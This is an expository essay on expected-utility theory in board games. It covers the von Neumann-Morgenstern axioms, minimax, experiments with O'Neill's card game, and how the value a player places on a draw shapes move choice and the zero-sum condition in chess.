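# Utility maximisation in board games: when the model holds and what defining utility requires

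## Utility, lotteries and the rules of a game

In decision theory and game theory, utility is a number that represents how an agent ranks one possible result against others. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The standard model in both fields is that a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Game theory applies this model where the result depends on the choices of several agents. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* lists two standard assumptions in the field, that everyone knows the structure of the game and that the players are expected-utility maximisers who know this about one another.

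Board games have been a stock example from the beginning. The mathematician John von Neumann published the first piece of the theory in 1928, in a paper on *Gesellschaftsspiele* (parlour games). He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built it into a general account of economic behaviour in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). A tournament player or a game-playing program seems to fit the model easily. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the player aims to maximise the expected value.

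The rules of a board game mostly don't settle what the players are maximising, even though those two numbers look as if they came straight from the rules. The rules of chess or Go settle how a game can end and who has won, but not what a player thinks of each ending or what risks she would take to get one rather than another. A utility function summarises those attitudes. In one kind of game, the rules and a single mild assumption are enough to settle what the players are maximising, but explaining why requires some formal apparatus.

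### How far the rules go

The textbook *Game Theory*, by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, opens with chess and defines game situations, game trees and strategies without mentioning utility. A game situation is a sequence of board positions, each reached from the last by one legal move. A game tree shows every game situation as a point, joined to the situations that one more move can produce. The root is the starting position, and it has 20 branches because White has 20 legal first moves. Each tip is a game that has ended in a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A strategy for one side is a function that assigns a legal move to every game situation in which that side is to move. One strategy for White and one for Black together determine a whole game.

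From these definitions, Maschler and colleagues prove that exactly one of three things is true of chess: White has a strategy that always wins, Black has one, or each side has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Every finished game fits one of the three cases. Now take a position with White to move, and suppose that every position one move ahead also fits one of them. If any of White's moves leads to a forced win for White, the current position is a forced win for White. If all of them lead to forced wins for Black, it is a forced win for Black. Otherwise, each side can guarantee at least a draw. The proof requires a finite game with no dice or card draws, in which players can see every earlier move. So every chess position has a perfect-play value, the result when neither side errs, though nobody knows that value for the starting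 position.

The theorem shows what a player can force, but not whether she wants it. The rules even let two players who would rather not fight on agree to a draw. If each player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, a player who could see the whole game tree would reason backward from the final positions, a method game theorists call backward induction. She would then play for the best result that her opponent cannot prevent.

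For that purpose she needs only an order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls a utility function "ordinal" when its numbers convey only an order, so 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. But no one sees the whole tree of chess. Real players choose between moves without knowing which results they lead to, and an order over results is not enough to make that choice.

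### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is how a game ends, described in as much detail as the player cares about. One player's possible outcomes might be just win, draw and loss, while another's might include winning by twelve points or winning with a particular sacrifice.

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A move in an unclear position is a lottery with, say, a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. The outcomes of a lottery can themselves be lotteries. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to choose either of two replies. After one of them, the player's chances of a win, a draw and a loss are 60%, 20% and 20%, and after the other they are 20%, 60% and 20%. Averaging these gives a single lottery of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the theory treats the two-stage and one-stage descriptions as the same prospect.

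Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory starts with preferences between lotteries and derives preferences between outcomes from them. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* acknowledges that this sounds bizarre, since people eat apples, not probabilities of apples. It is much less odd in a board game, because each move is a lottery over outcomes and players cannot choose a win directly until the very end.

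### The four axioms

In *Utility Theory*, Fishburn describes the subject as concerned with people's preferences and with assumptions under which numbers can usefully represent them. For lotteries, the usual assumptions are four axioms. The wording below follows the HET Website, which takes its version from N. E. Jensen's 1967 paper. The 1944 book has a slightly different list, with no explicit independence axiom.

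- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the player prefers one of them or is indifferent. When her opponent offers a draw in a messy middlegame, she can say whether she would rather have the draw or her chances on the board, or that she doesn't mind which.
- Transitivity: if she prefers lottery A to lottery B and B to C, she prefers A to C. A player who would rather attack than trade queens, and would rather trade queens than accept the draw, would rather attack than accept the draw.
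- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse. With a win, a draw and a loss as A, B and C, there is a chance of winning high enough that she would gamble the draw on it, and a chance low enough that she would not. A player who refused to risk a safe draw at any odds short of certainty would break this axiom.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when somebody mixes the same chance of the same third thing into both. Say she would rather prepare one opening than another for tomorrow's game. There is a 10% chance that her opponent will not turn up, and then she wins by default whatever she has prepared. That 10% is no reason to switch openings.

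Transitivity constrains one player's preferences, not the results of games. Ann can usually beat Ben, Ben usually beat Carla, and Carla usually beat Ann, even if everyone's preferences are transitive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern list the strength of chess players in a tournament among the relations that lack transitivity.

They had more doubts about completeness. They thought it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two things she prefers nor call them equally desirable, and they left it as a question of fact how often this happens. A mathematical theory is still possible without the axiom, but utility becomes a vector of several numbers instead of a single number. A chess player who cannot compare a dull draw with an exciting loss would have incomplete preferences.

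### The theorem and its limits

The theorem runs in both directions. A player's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery $L$ is

$$EU(L) = \sum_{o} P_L(o)\,u(o),$$

where $P_L(o)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $o$. The numbers $u(o)$ are her von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, or VNM utilities for short.

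The construction is simple enough to carry out on an actual person. Her best outcome is assigned utility 1 and her worst 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $a$ at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $a$ and the worst otherwise. The axioms guarantee that exactly one such probability exists. For chess, with a win at 1 and a loss at 0, this procedure yields the draw value, which the rules of chess do not determine.

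In von Neumann and Morgenstern's own illustration, someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. She can have either the coffee or a cup that a coin toss will fill with tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, then coffee lies closer to tea than to milk on her utility scale. She only has to choose between the two options, without estimating how much more she likes one drink than another.

If $u$ works as a utility function, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, and no other function does. A scale that puts a win at 1 and a loss at −1 is therefore equivalent to one that puts them at 1 and 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern point out that temperature was measured on this kind of scale before physicists had an absolute zero.

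Stretching the scale unevenly can change which choice has the higher expected utility, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which someone decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has a utility of 0, being dry with an umbrella 5, and being dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. This is why ranking a win above a draw and a draw above a loss is not enough to define a utility function for chess.

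The theorem does not imply that anyone calculates utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory, an agent "chooses" an action if she takes it when another was available, whether or not she deliberates. Many theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson in defining utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable, so bees and business firms can have it as well as people. This definition may be so broad that any behaviour would fit it. Other philosophers object to inferring mental states from behaviour. The encyclopedia's entry on rational choice cites Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg for the objection that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one, since formulas that do not maximise expected utility could represent the same preferences.

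The theorem also does not explain where preferences come from or show that real people satisfy the axioms, and it has no separate place for the pleasure of taking a chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern raised this last objection themselves. They replied that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the thing it is legitimate to average, and that within their axioms nobody can state a special utility of gambling without contradiction. A chess player who loves wild positions for their own sake can fit the theory only if "won a wild game" and "won a dull game" count as different outcomes.

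### When only winning and losing matter

Suppose a player cares about two outcomes, winning ($W$) and losing ($L$), and prefers winning. Her probability of winning, $p$, completely describes any lottery she can face, because she loses with probability $1-p$.

It follows from independence that she prefers the larger $p$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are two chances of winning, with $\alpha$ smaller than $\beta$. Call the better gamble $r = \beta W + (1-\beta)L$. She prefers $W$ to $L$, so independence lets us mix both with the same chance $1-\beta$ of losing:

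$$r = \beta W + (1-\beta)L \;\succ\; \beta L + (1-\beta)L = L,$$

where $\succ$ means "she prefers". So any chance of winning beats a certain loss. Now mix again. Let $\gamma = \alpha/\beta$, which is less than 1, and compare $r$ with a gamble that keeps $r$ with probability $\gamma$ and replaces it with a certain loss otherwise:

$$r = \gamma r + (1-\gamma)r \;\succ\; \gamma r + (1-\gamma)L = \alpha W + (1-\alpha)L.$$

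The right-hand side is the gamble with the smaller chance of winning, which is what we wanted to show. HET Website proves the same lemma for any pair of lotteries. The other three axioms then hold automatically, because the numbers from 0 to 1 have a complete and transitive order, with no gaps that would violate continuity. The axioms therefore reduce to preferring the gamble with the larger $p$.

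A move that wins with probability $p$ and otherwise loses has expected utility $p\,u(W) + (1-p)\,u(L)$, or $u(L) + p\,[u(W)-u(L)]$, which rises with $p$ whenever $u(W) > u(L)$. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, expected utility is $p$. With 1 and −1 it is $2p-1$, and with 100 and 99 it is $99+p$. All three rank every pair of moves in the same way, so maximising expected utility is the same policy as maximising win probability.

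Attitudes to risk play no part in a game with only two outcomes, though they matter a great deal with money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and thought it sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for it but foolish for a pauper. The standard explanation is that each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many, so utility plotted against money is a curve, and the two men are at different places on it. A game with two outcomes has only two points to plot, and two points always lie on a straight line, so there is no curvature to reflect an attitude to risk.

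So a cautious player and a reckless one who agree about the probabilities must rank all the moves in the same order. Suppose one move leads to a quiet position with a 60% chance of winning. Another leads, with equal probability, to a position with a 90% chance or to one with a 30% chance. The second move also gives a 60% chance of winning overall, so a player who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer either, even if the second feels more dangerous. If she does prefer the quiet position, she disagrees with these probabilities, cares about something besides winning, such as avoiding stress, or is making a mistake.

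When a game can end in only two ways, its rules nearly determine a player's utility function. The only further assumption needed is that she prefers winning and cares about nothing else. With a third possible result, this is no longer enough. In chess, for example, a player's order of preference over win, draw and loss doesn't determine the utility of a draw relative to the other two.

### Playing against someone

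When both players care only about winning, White's utilities can be set at 1 for a White win and 0 for a Black win, and Black's at 0 and 1, so the total is always 1. Subtracting a half from every utility makes the total 0. A zero-sum game is a two-player game whose utilities can be put on scales like these, so that one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The definition allows a choice of scales because the VNM utilities of different people have no common unit. The game is still zero-sum if White needs the prize money for the rent and Black is only passing the time. If a draw is also possible, the game might not be zero-sum, because both players may value a draw highly.

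The idea of maximising is also problematic when a player has an opponent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared Robinson Crusoe with someone who trades with other people. Crusoe has an ordinary maximum problem because he faces only "dead" facts, and even the weather follows statistical laws. The trader also wants the best result, but it depends on variables controlled by other people, who want the best result for themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They denied that probability theory could turn it back into Crusoe's problem, because a statistical assumption about the other people ignores the fact that they are reasoning too.

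This is a serious problem for anyone who speaks of *the* probability of winning from a position. For two-player zero-sum games, von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided it with minimax, which chooses the strategy whose worst-case result is best. Another approach is to assign probabilities to the moves this particular opponent will make and continue averaging over outcomes. The two approaches can recommend different moves.

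### Three numbers that people call utility

Much confusion about utility in games comes from using the word for several different numbers. For example, a strong player might have an extra pawn against a beginner in an endgame that is a draw with best play.

The utilities of the final outcomes are the numbers the strong player assigns to a win, a draw and a loss. They reflect her preferences among finished games, and the position on the board does not affect them.

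The expected utility of the position is the average of those numbers over the ways the game may end from here. It depends on how both sides will play. It may be close to the utility of a win against this beginner, who will probably go wrong, but it is the utility of a draw against a perfect defender. When only winning and losing matter, and they are scored 1 and 0, the expected utility is the probability of winning.

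An evaluation function gives an unfinished position a numerical score to guide the choice of moves. One that counts material, with a pawn as the unit, scores this endgame +1, whoever the opponent is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed players who can carry out every calculation that their information allows, and such players would not need a score of this kind. All other players need one because the game tree is too big to search completely.

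An evaluation score can be a good guide to moves even when averaging it is misleading. Suppose that, in a game without draws, a score of +1 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, +9 to 99% and −5 to 3%. One move leads for certain to +1. Another leads with equal probability to +9 or −5, for an average score of +2. The second move has the higher average score but wins only 51% of the time, while the first wins 60%. The VNM theorem justifies averaging utilities because they are constructed to be averaged, but it doesn't justify averaging pawn counts.

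### What a definition of utility has to supply

To say what a board game player is maximising, one has to specify four things. The first is the list of outcomes, which is easy to make too short. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, required an outcome to have the same worth whatever else turns out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice illustrates this with a shopper who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, but not both, before an outing with friends. "I bring a racquet to the beach" is a proper outcome, but "I have a racquet" is not, because its worth depends on whether the friends go to the beach or to the courts. By the same standard, "a draw" is not a proper outcome for a player who would be delighted with it against a champion and annoyed with it against a novice.

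Defining utility next requires preferences over lotteries on those outcomes. A ranking of the outcomes alone is enough only when there are just two.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in expected utility to be long-run frequencies. This interpretation suits dice and cards but fits a chess middlegame poorly, since most such positions never recur between the same two players. Probabilities can instead be the player's own degrees of belief, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, and the expected utility formula works with any of these interpretations. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that a reader who disliked frequencies could axiomatise probability and preference together. Two players with identical utilities may reasonably choose different moves if they have different views about the opponent.

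Finally, defining utility requires choosing a unit of play: the move, the game, the match or the whole evening. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided comparing events at different times by placing all the events they considered at one standard moment. A chess player has to pick that moment for herself. If she picks the end of the match, the worth of each game's result depends on the match score. The choice also affects a popular defence of maximising expected utility, that it gives the best average result over many repetitions. This defence assumes that winning one trial adds the same amount to the total whatever happens in the others. That assumption fails for a player who cares only about winning the match, because winning a game after the match is decided adds nothing.

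## A card game with only a win or a loss

In a game with two possible results, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require a player who prefers winning to choose the larger chance of winning. Real people may not have the consistent preferences that the axioms assume. O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, described an experiment that tested whether people would play minimax. Pairs of people played a simple card game repeatedly, and each round had one winner and one loser. O'Neill chose a game with two results so that he could make a precise prediction without measuring how much anyone valued money.

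### Why two results are enough

Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, explain that earlier experimenters had to assume that a subject's utility depended only on her own payoff and increased linearly with it. If the relationship is not linear, the prediction changes.

Suppose Ann and Ben each secretly choose left or right. Ann gets $4 if both choose left, $1 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. Ben wants to mix his choices so that Ann can't gain by favouring one side. If her utility is the number of dollars she gets, he should choose left with probability $q$, where $4q = 1-q$, so $q$ is 20%. If her utility is the square root of that number, the condition is $2q = 1-q$, and he should choose left a third of the time. An experimenter who sees Ben choosing left a third of the time can't tell whether he has departed from the theory or has correctly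 guessed Ann's attitude to risk.

This problem doesn't arise when there are only two results. If a win pays a nickel and a loss pays nothing, two cards have the same expected utility exactly when they have the same chance of winning, whatever the nickel is worth to the player.

Walker and Wooders point out in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* that a curved utility function don't matter even over the 105 rounds that O'Neill's subjects played, when a subject could go home with many different totals, from nothing to $5.25. They cite a result by Wooders and Shachat that the repeated game has a single equilibrium, in which both players mix independently in every round in the same proportions as in a single round, whatever their attitudes to risk. (In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.) These strategies are an equilibrium because, if my opponent mixes so that all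 my cards have the same chance of winning, nothing I do can change the probabilities of my possible totals, so my attitude to risk gives me no reason to play differently.

The prediction still depends on the assumption that subjects care only about getting more nickels. A subject who is bored or feels sorry for the opponent may not behave as predicted.

### The solution of the game

Two players each hold a Joker, an Ace, a Deuce and a Trey, and they each show one card at the same time. Player 1 wins if both show the Joker or if they show two different number cards. Otherwise, player 2 wins. The table below gives the result for player 1 and follows the layout in Okano's *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment* (2014).

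| Player 1's card | Player 2: Joker | Player 2: Ace | Player 2: Deuce | Player 2: Trey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joker | Win | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Ace | Loss | Loss | Win | Win |
| Deuce | Loss | Win | Loss | Win |
| Trey | Loss | Win | Win | Loss |

Whichever card either player settles on, the other has a card that beats it. So both players have to be unpredictable.

The three number cards play the same part in the game, so suppose that player 2 shows the Joker with probability $q$ and each number card with probability $(1-q)/3$. If player 1 shows the Joker, she wins with probability $q$. If she shows a number card, she wins when player 2 shows either of the other two numbers, which has probability $2(1-q)/3$. Player 2 wants to keep the larger of these chances as small as possible, and he does this by making them equal:

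$$q = \tfrac{2}{3}(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q = 0.4.$$

He therefore shows the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, and player 1 wins 40% of the rounds whatever she does. The same calculation for player 1 gives the same mix. If she shows the Joker with probability $p$, she wins with probability $p$ against a Joker and $2(1-p)/3$ against a number card. These are equal at $p = 0.4$, which gives her a 40% chance of winning whatever player 2 does.

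So the most that player 1 can guarantee herself is also the least that player 2 can hold her to. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Let $a_{ij}$ be player 1's utility when she uses strategy $i$ and her opponent uses strategy $j$, and let $p$ and $q$ now stand for whole lists of probabilities, one for each strategy. Then

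$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{i,j} p_i\,a_{ij}\,q_j \;=\; \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\,\sum_{i,j} p_i\,a_{ij}\,q_j .$$

The number on both sides is called the value of the game. With a win at 1 and a loss at 0, the value of O'Neill's game to player 1 is 0.4. Without mixing, the two sides would differ, because player 1 could guarantee only 0 and player 2 could not keep her below 1.

### What O'Neill's subjects did

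O'Neill studied 25 fixed pairs of subjects. He reported that their average frequencies and shares of wins were almost exactly what minimax predicts, but that individuals varied more than it predicts. The averages and extremes below are calculated from the figures Walker and Wooders print for each subject.

| | Minimax | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's use of the Joker | 40% | 36% | 16% | 54% |
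| Player 2's use of the Joker | 40% | 43% | 23% | 72% |
| Rounds won by player 1 | 40% | 41% | 30% | 54% |

Even if everyone plays minimax, random draws will produce some spread around 40%. Over 105 rounds, the standard deviation would be about five percentage points, so nearly all the subjects should have used the Joker between 30% and 50% of the time. The subject at 16% is about five standard deviations from the prediction, and the one at 72% is almost seven. The averages were close to the prediction partly because individual subjects' errors cancelled out.

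The player at 72% was a player 2, and his opponent could have won much more often than she did. Her Joker wins whenever he shows his. She won 83% of the rounds in which she played it and 21% of the others, but she played it only a third of the time and won 42% of the rounds overall. If she had played it every time and he had kept to his habits, she would have won 72%. He might well have noticed and changed, but she could have tried playing it more often.

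Walker and Wooders also tested the whole group for this kind of missed opportunity. In equilibrium, a player should win equally often with the Joker and with the other cards. They rejected this at the 5% level for 10 of the 50 subjects, when 2.5 rejections would be expected by chance. The joint hypothesis that all 50 subjects met this condition had a p-value of about $10^{-14}$. Top tennis players passed the same test on their serves. Fifteen subjects did not choose independently from round to round, and 13 of these switched between the Joker and the other cards too often. People trying to be random often make this mistake because a long run of the same card doesn't look random to them.

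Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, had already reanalysed O'Neill's data and found less support for minimax than he had. Successive choices were strongly correlated, and several players' choices depended on their opponents' earlier ones. Players showed no sign of moving closer to minimax as they gained experience. Brown and Rosenthal concluded that the players did not think minimax was the right model of their opponents.

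If that is right, some of the departures from minimax may have been attempts to win more often. Minimax gives player 1 a 40% chance of winning against any opponent, but if her opponent's play has a pattern, she can do better by exploiting it. If he plays minimax, all her cards win equally often, so she loses nothing by playing the Joker every time until he notices. Playing it only 40% of the time protects her against an opponent who might find a pattern in her own play. O'Neill's experiment tests at once whether people want to win, what they expect from their opponents, and whether they can produce a random sequence, so when play departs from minimax, we can't tell which of these was responsible.

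### Teams and professionals

Okano's *Minimax Play by Teams* (2008) reports an experiment at the University of Tokyo in which some students played O'Neill's game alone and others played in teams of two who could talk before each choice. Each person earned 50 yen per win in either condition. They played 150 rounds for money, but a computer fault interrupted one session at round 133, so Okano used only the first 132 rounds.

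Okano compared 36 teams with 36 individuals. At the 5% level, he could reject minimax frequencies for three teams and eight individuals, with 1.8 rejections expected by chance in each group. The test for equal win rates also gave three rejections for teams and eight for individuals. In his 2014 paper, Okano split the data into halves and found that individuals who used the Joker often in the first half tended to do so in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.71. For teams, the correlation was only 0.11. So individuals seem to have had stable habits that opponents could have exploited, while teams mostly did not.

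Okano suggested in 2008 that people working alone have trouble noticing that their own play is unprofitable. Some individual players kept playing the Joker even though they kept losing with it, while teams showed no such tendency. This suggests a limit on reasoning, since a student with a partner has no obvious reason to care more about winning 50 yen. But the teams' choices were also correlated from round to round, mostly because they repeated themselves too often, and Okano's further experiments did not settle what caused the difference between individuals and teams.

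Professional athletes might also do better, because some of them have to be unpredictable for a living. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, brought soccer players into the laboratory and gave them a two-by-two game modelled on the penalty kick. The professionals played very close to the equilibrium and chose independently from round to round, while college students did not. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found the same difference in O'Neill's game, which was new to both groups. Levitt and colleagues quote the professionals' average frequencies in that game as 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4%. Minimax could be rejected for only about 5% of the professionals, which is what chance would produce.

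Levitt and colleagues tried to repeat this with other people. They recruited 24 students, 52 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker and 32 people from three American professional soccer clubs, nearly all of them roster players, for O'Neill's game. Students earned 25 cents for a win and poker players $1. The averages were again within a few points of the prediction, but statistical tests rejected minimax for roughly 20% to 45% of individuals, depending on the group and the role. One soccer player never played one of his four cards. In a two-card game where each player should have chosen red 67% of the time, students chose it 61% of the time and poker players 56%.

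So two samples of professional soccer players gave opposite results. Palacios-Huerta and Volij thought their players had carried a skill from the field into the laboratory. Levitt and colleagues thought theirs had not, and none of their soccer players spontaneously said that the game reminded him of penalty kicks. Okano also describes a 2010 re-analysis by Wooders that raises doubts about the original result. Many of the professionals' frequencies were too close to the prediction, since truly random choices would have varied more. Professionals who overplayed a card in the first half also tended to underplay it in the second, as one would expect from somebody who keeps a rough count and corrects it rather than drawing at random each time.

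The most direct evidence on maximising comes from a treatment in which Levitt and colleagues had poker players face a computer. For 13 of them, the computer chose each of its four cards with probability 25% and never adapted, so the players only had to discover a fixed set of chances. The best reply was to play the Joker's equivalent in every round in one role and never in the other, which wins 62.5% of the time on average. The poker players won 57.5%, and 12 of the 13 beat the computer, but none reached 62.5%, which would have been hard because they had to discover the computer's habits first. In the two-card game, they won only 50.9% when the best reply would have won 75%. People seem to move towards a higher chance of winning when they can find it, but they often don't find it.

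### Paying people in chances of a prize

Economists have also tried to use the two-outcome argument in experiments. Many experiments need subjects who are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the expected amount of whatever the experimenter pays them, but people are often not risk neutral about money. In *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) had subjects bargain over lottery tickets instead. Each ticket gave its owner a further 1% chance of winning a fixed prize.

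In theory, this makes everybody risk neutral about tickets. A subject either wins the prize or doesn't, so each extra ticket raises her expected utility by the same amount, however she feels about money. She should be indifferent between 50 tickets for certain and a coin toss that gives her 100 tickets or none, because both give her an even chance of the prize.

Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) tested this in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior, but Binary Lotteries Do Even Worse*. They gave subjects a series of choices between lotteries and asked them to put values on lotteries, paying one group in money and the other in tickets. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality than the one paid in money.

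This is a problem for the two-outcome derivation as a description of people. The derivation requires people to want to win and also to treat a chance of getting a chance as a single overall chance. Subjects who are cautious about tickets don't combine the chances this way. They treat tickets as if they were valuable in themselves, like money. Such a person might still choose a 60% chance of the prize over a 50% chance if offered the two directly.

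In a board game, the chances nearly always come in stages, because a move leads to a position and the position leads to a result. If players treat good positions as these subjects treated tickets, some who only want to win will still prefer a quiet position to a gamble between a better and a worse one with the same overall chance of winning. This is a guess, because Selten and colleagues didn't study chess players. But it makes the derivation much safer as a standard for what a player who only wants to win should do than as a prediction of what she will do.

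### What minimax adds to expected utility

Someone who satisfied all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms still wouldn't have to value O'Neill's game at 0.4. The axioms are about lotteries with given probabilities, and the rules of the card game don't give a probability for each of the opponent's cards. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, credit McClennen with noticing this gap in 1976 and set out to fill it with further axioms.

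They consider a player who compares whole tables like the one above. She picks the row, something outside her control picks the column, and each cell contains an outcome or a lottery over outcomes. Their axioms are about her preferences between tables with the same numbers of rows and columns:

- Completeness, transitivity and continuity, as before, but applied to tables.
- Certainty-independence: if she prefers one table to another, she still does after somebody mixes the same lottery, in the same proportion, into every cell of both.
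- Monotonicity: if one table is at least as good as another in every cell, she likes it at least as much.
- Non-degeneracy: she isn't indifferent between all tables.
- Strategic uncertainty aversion/appeal: if somebody replaces two columns with their weighted average, so that both columns become the same, she is at least as well off as before. If somebody does this to two rows, she is at most as well off as before.

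Certainty-independence has to be weaker than the usual independence axiom, which would also allow mixing in tables whose cells differ. Suppose that one table gives her a win if her opponent chooses left and another gives her a win if he chooses right, whatever she does. Against someone who wants her to lose, each table is worth nothing. A 50:50 mixture of the two is worth more, because it gives her an even chance of winning in every cell, but the usual axiom would require her to be indifferent between the mixture and either table.

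Only the last axiom goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern, by bringing in an opponent. Monotonicity and non-degeneracy are standard in theories of choice under uncertainty, and certainty-independence is weaker than the original independence axiom. In a 1990 draft, Hart and colleagues explained the new axiom by saying that control over strategies matters less when the outcome depends less on them. Averaging two columns reduces the opponent's control, which is good for a player who thinks he will use it against her, while averaging two rows reduces her own control.

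O'Neill's game shows how the proof works. Replacing every column with the average of the four columns, weighted 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, puts a 40% chance of winning in each cell. By repeated use of the axiom, she likes this new table at least as much as the original, so the original is worth at most a 40% chance. Replacing the rows in the same way also puts a 40% chance in each cell, but this time the axiom implies that she likes the new table at most as much as the original, so the original is worth at least 40%. It is therefore worth exactly 40%. By the minimax theorem, suitable weights exist for every finite table.

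Hart and colleagues prove that a player satisfies all these axioms if and only if she has a VNM utility function over lotteries and ranks tables by their value, the best expected utility she can guarantee. They also prove a version for tables of different sizes, in which removing a row can't help her, removing a column can't hurt her, and adding an average of two existing rows makes no difference.

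The subject whose opponent showed the Joker in 72% of rounds could have violated the new axiom while satisfying every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom. If she had expected him to go on doing this, she would have valued the game at 72%. Averaging the columns would have cut that to 40%, leaving her worse off, which the new axiom forbids. The axiom therefore rules out relying on an opponent's weaknesses. This is sensible caution against an opponent she knows nothing about, but it gives up wins against one whose habits she has watched for a hundred rounds.

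Even a player who accepts the axiom isn't committed to the 40:20:20:20 mix. Hart and colleagues note that justifying the value as a way of ranking games does not automatically justify playing the strategy that guarantees that value.

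## Draws in chess and Diplomacy

Every round of O'Neill's card game ended in a win or a loss, so he didn't need to know how much his subjects valued a nickel. Chess games can also end in a draw, so a player who knows her order of preference and the probability of each result after each move may still not know which of two moves is better for her. She also needs to know how much she values a draw, $d$, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

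Suppose she has to choose between a risky move and a solid one:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected utility | If $d = 1/2$ | If $d = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky move | 45% | 15% | 40% | $0.45 + 0.15d$ | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Solid move | 20% | 70% | 10% | $0.20 + 0.70d$ | 0.550 | 0.433 |

The risky move adds 25 percentage points of wins and gives up 55 points of draws, so the moves are equally good when $0.25 = 0.55d$, which makes the draw value $d$ about 0.45. A player with a higher draw value should play the solid move, and a player with a lower one should play the risky move. Two players who care only about the result and agree about every probability can therefore choose different moves without either making a mistake, which could not happen in a game with only two outcomes.

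The half point for a draw comes from tournament scoring, not from the rules of play, and the value a player places on a draw, $d$, can differ from it. If a draw is enough to win her the match, for example, her $d$ is 1.

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a draw is worth exactly half to a player who wants the highest expected rating under the Elo system, the standard method of rating chess players. Her rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $K$ is a constant, $S$ is her score of 1, ½ or 0, and $E$ is the score that the two ratings predict. A draw with a much stronger opponent raises her rating and a draw with a weaker one lowers it, but the change is always halfway between those for a win and a loss. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes why the international correspondence chess federation wanted to replace its Elo-based system. Its players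 can take weeks over a move, and draws are nearly inevitable at the top. The old system barely moved ratings after a draw and did not allow for the possibility that a draw's value varies with the opponents' relative strength. "Value" there means what a draw reveals about the players' strength, not how much they want one. But a new rating formula could change how much a draw is worth to anyone who plays for rating points.

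### When chess is zero-sum

Let $d_W$ and $d_B$ be White's and Black's draw values. The game is zero-sum if multiplying Black's utilities by some positive number $a$ makes the two players' utilities add up to the same total, $c$, after every result. The three results give three equations:

$$\text{White wins: } 1 + 0 = c, \qquad \text{Black wins: } 0 + a = c, \qquad \text{draw: } d_W + a\,d_B = c.$$

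The first two make both $c$ and $a$ equal to 1, and the third then becomes

$$d_W + d_B = 1.$$

If each player values a loss at 0 and a win at 1, chess is zero-sum when both value a draw at 0.5, or when one values it at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, but not when both value it at 0.6. The players always rank the three results in opposite orders, but they can still agree about lotteries. Let $d_W$ and $d_B$ be the values White and Black place on a draw. Both prefer a draw to a gamble in which White wins with probability $p$ and Black wins otherwise if $d_W > p$ and $d_B > 1-p$. Some $p$ satisfies both conditions exactly when the draw values add to more than 1. If they add to less than 1, there is some gamble that both players prefer to a draw.

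A real draw offer is a little more complicated, because the game might end in a draw anyway. Say that playing on gives White a win with probability $w$, a draw with probability $r$ and a loss with probability $l$. She gains by agreeing to a draw now if $d_W > w + r\,d_W$, which simplifies to

$$d_W > \frac{w}{w+l}.$$

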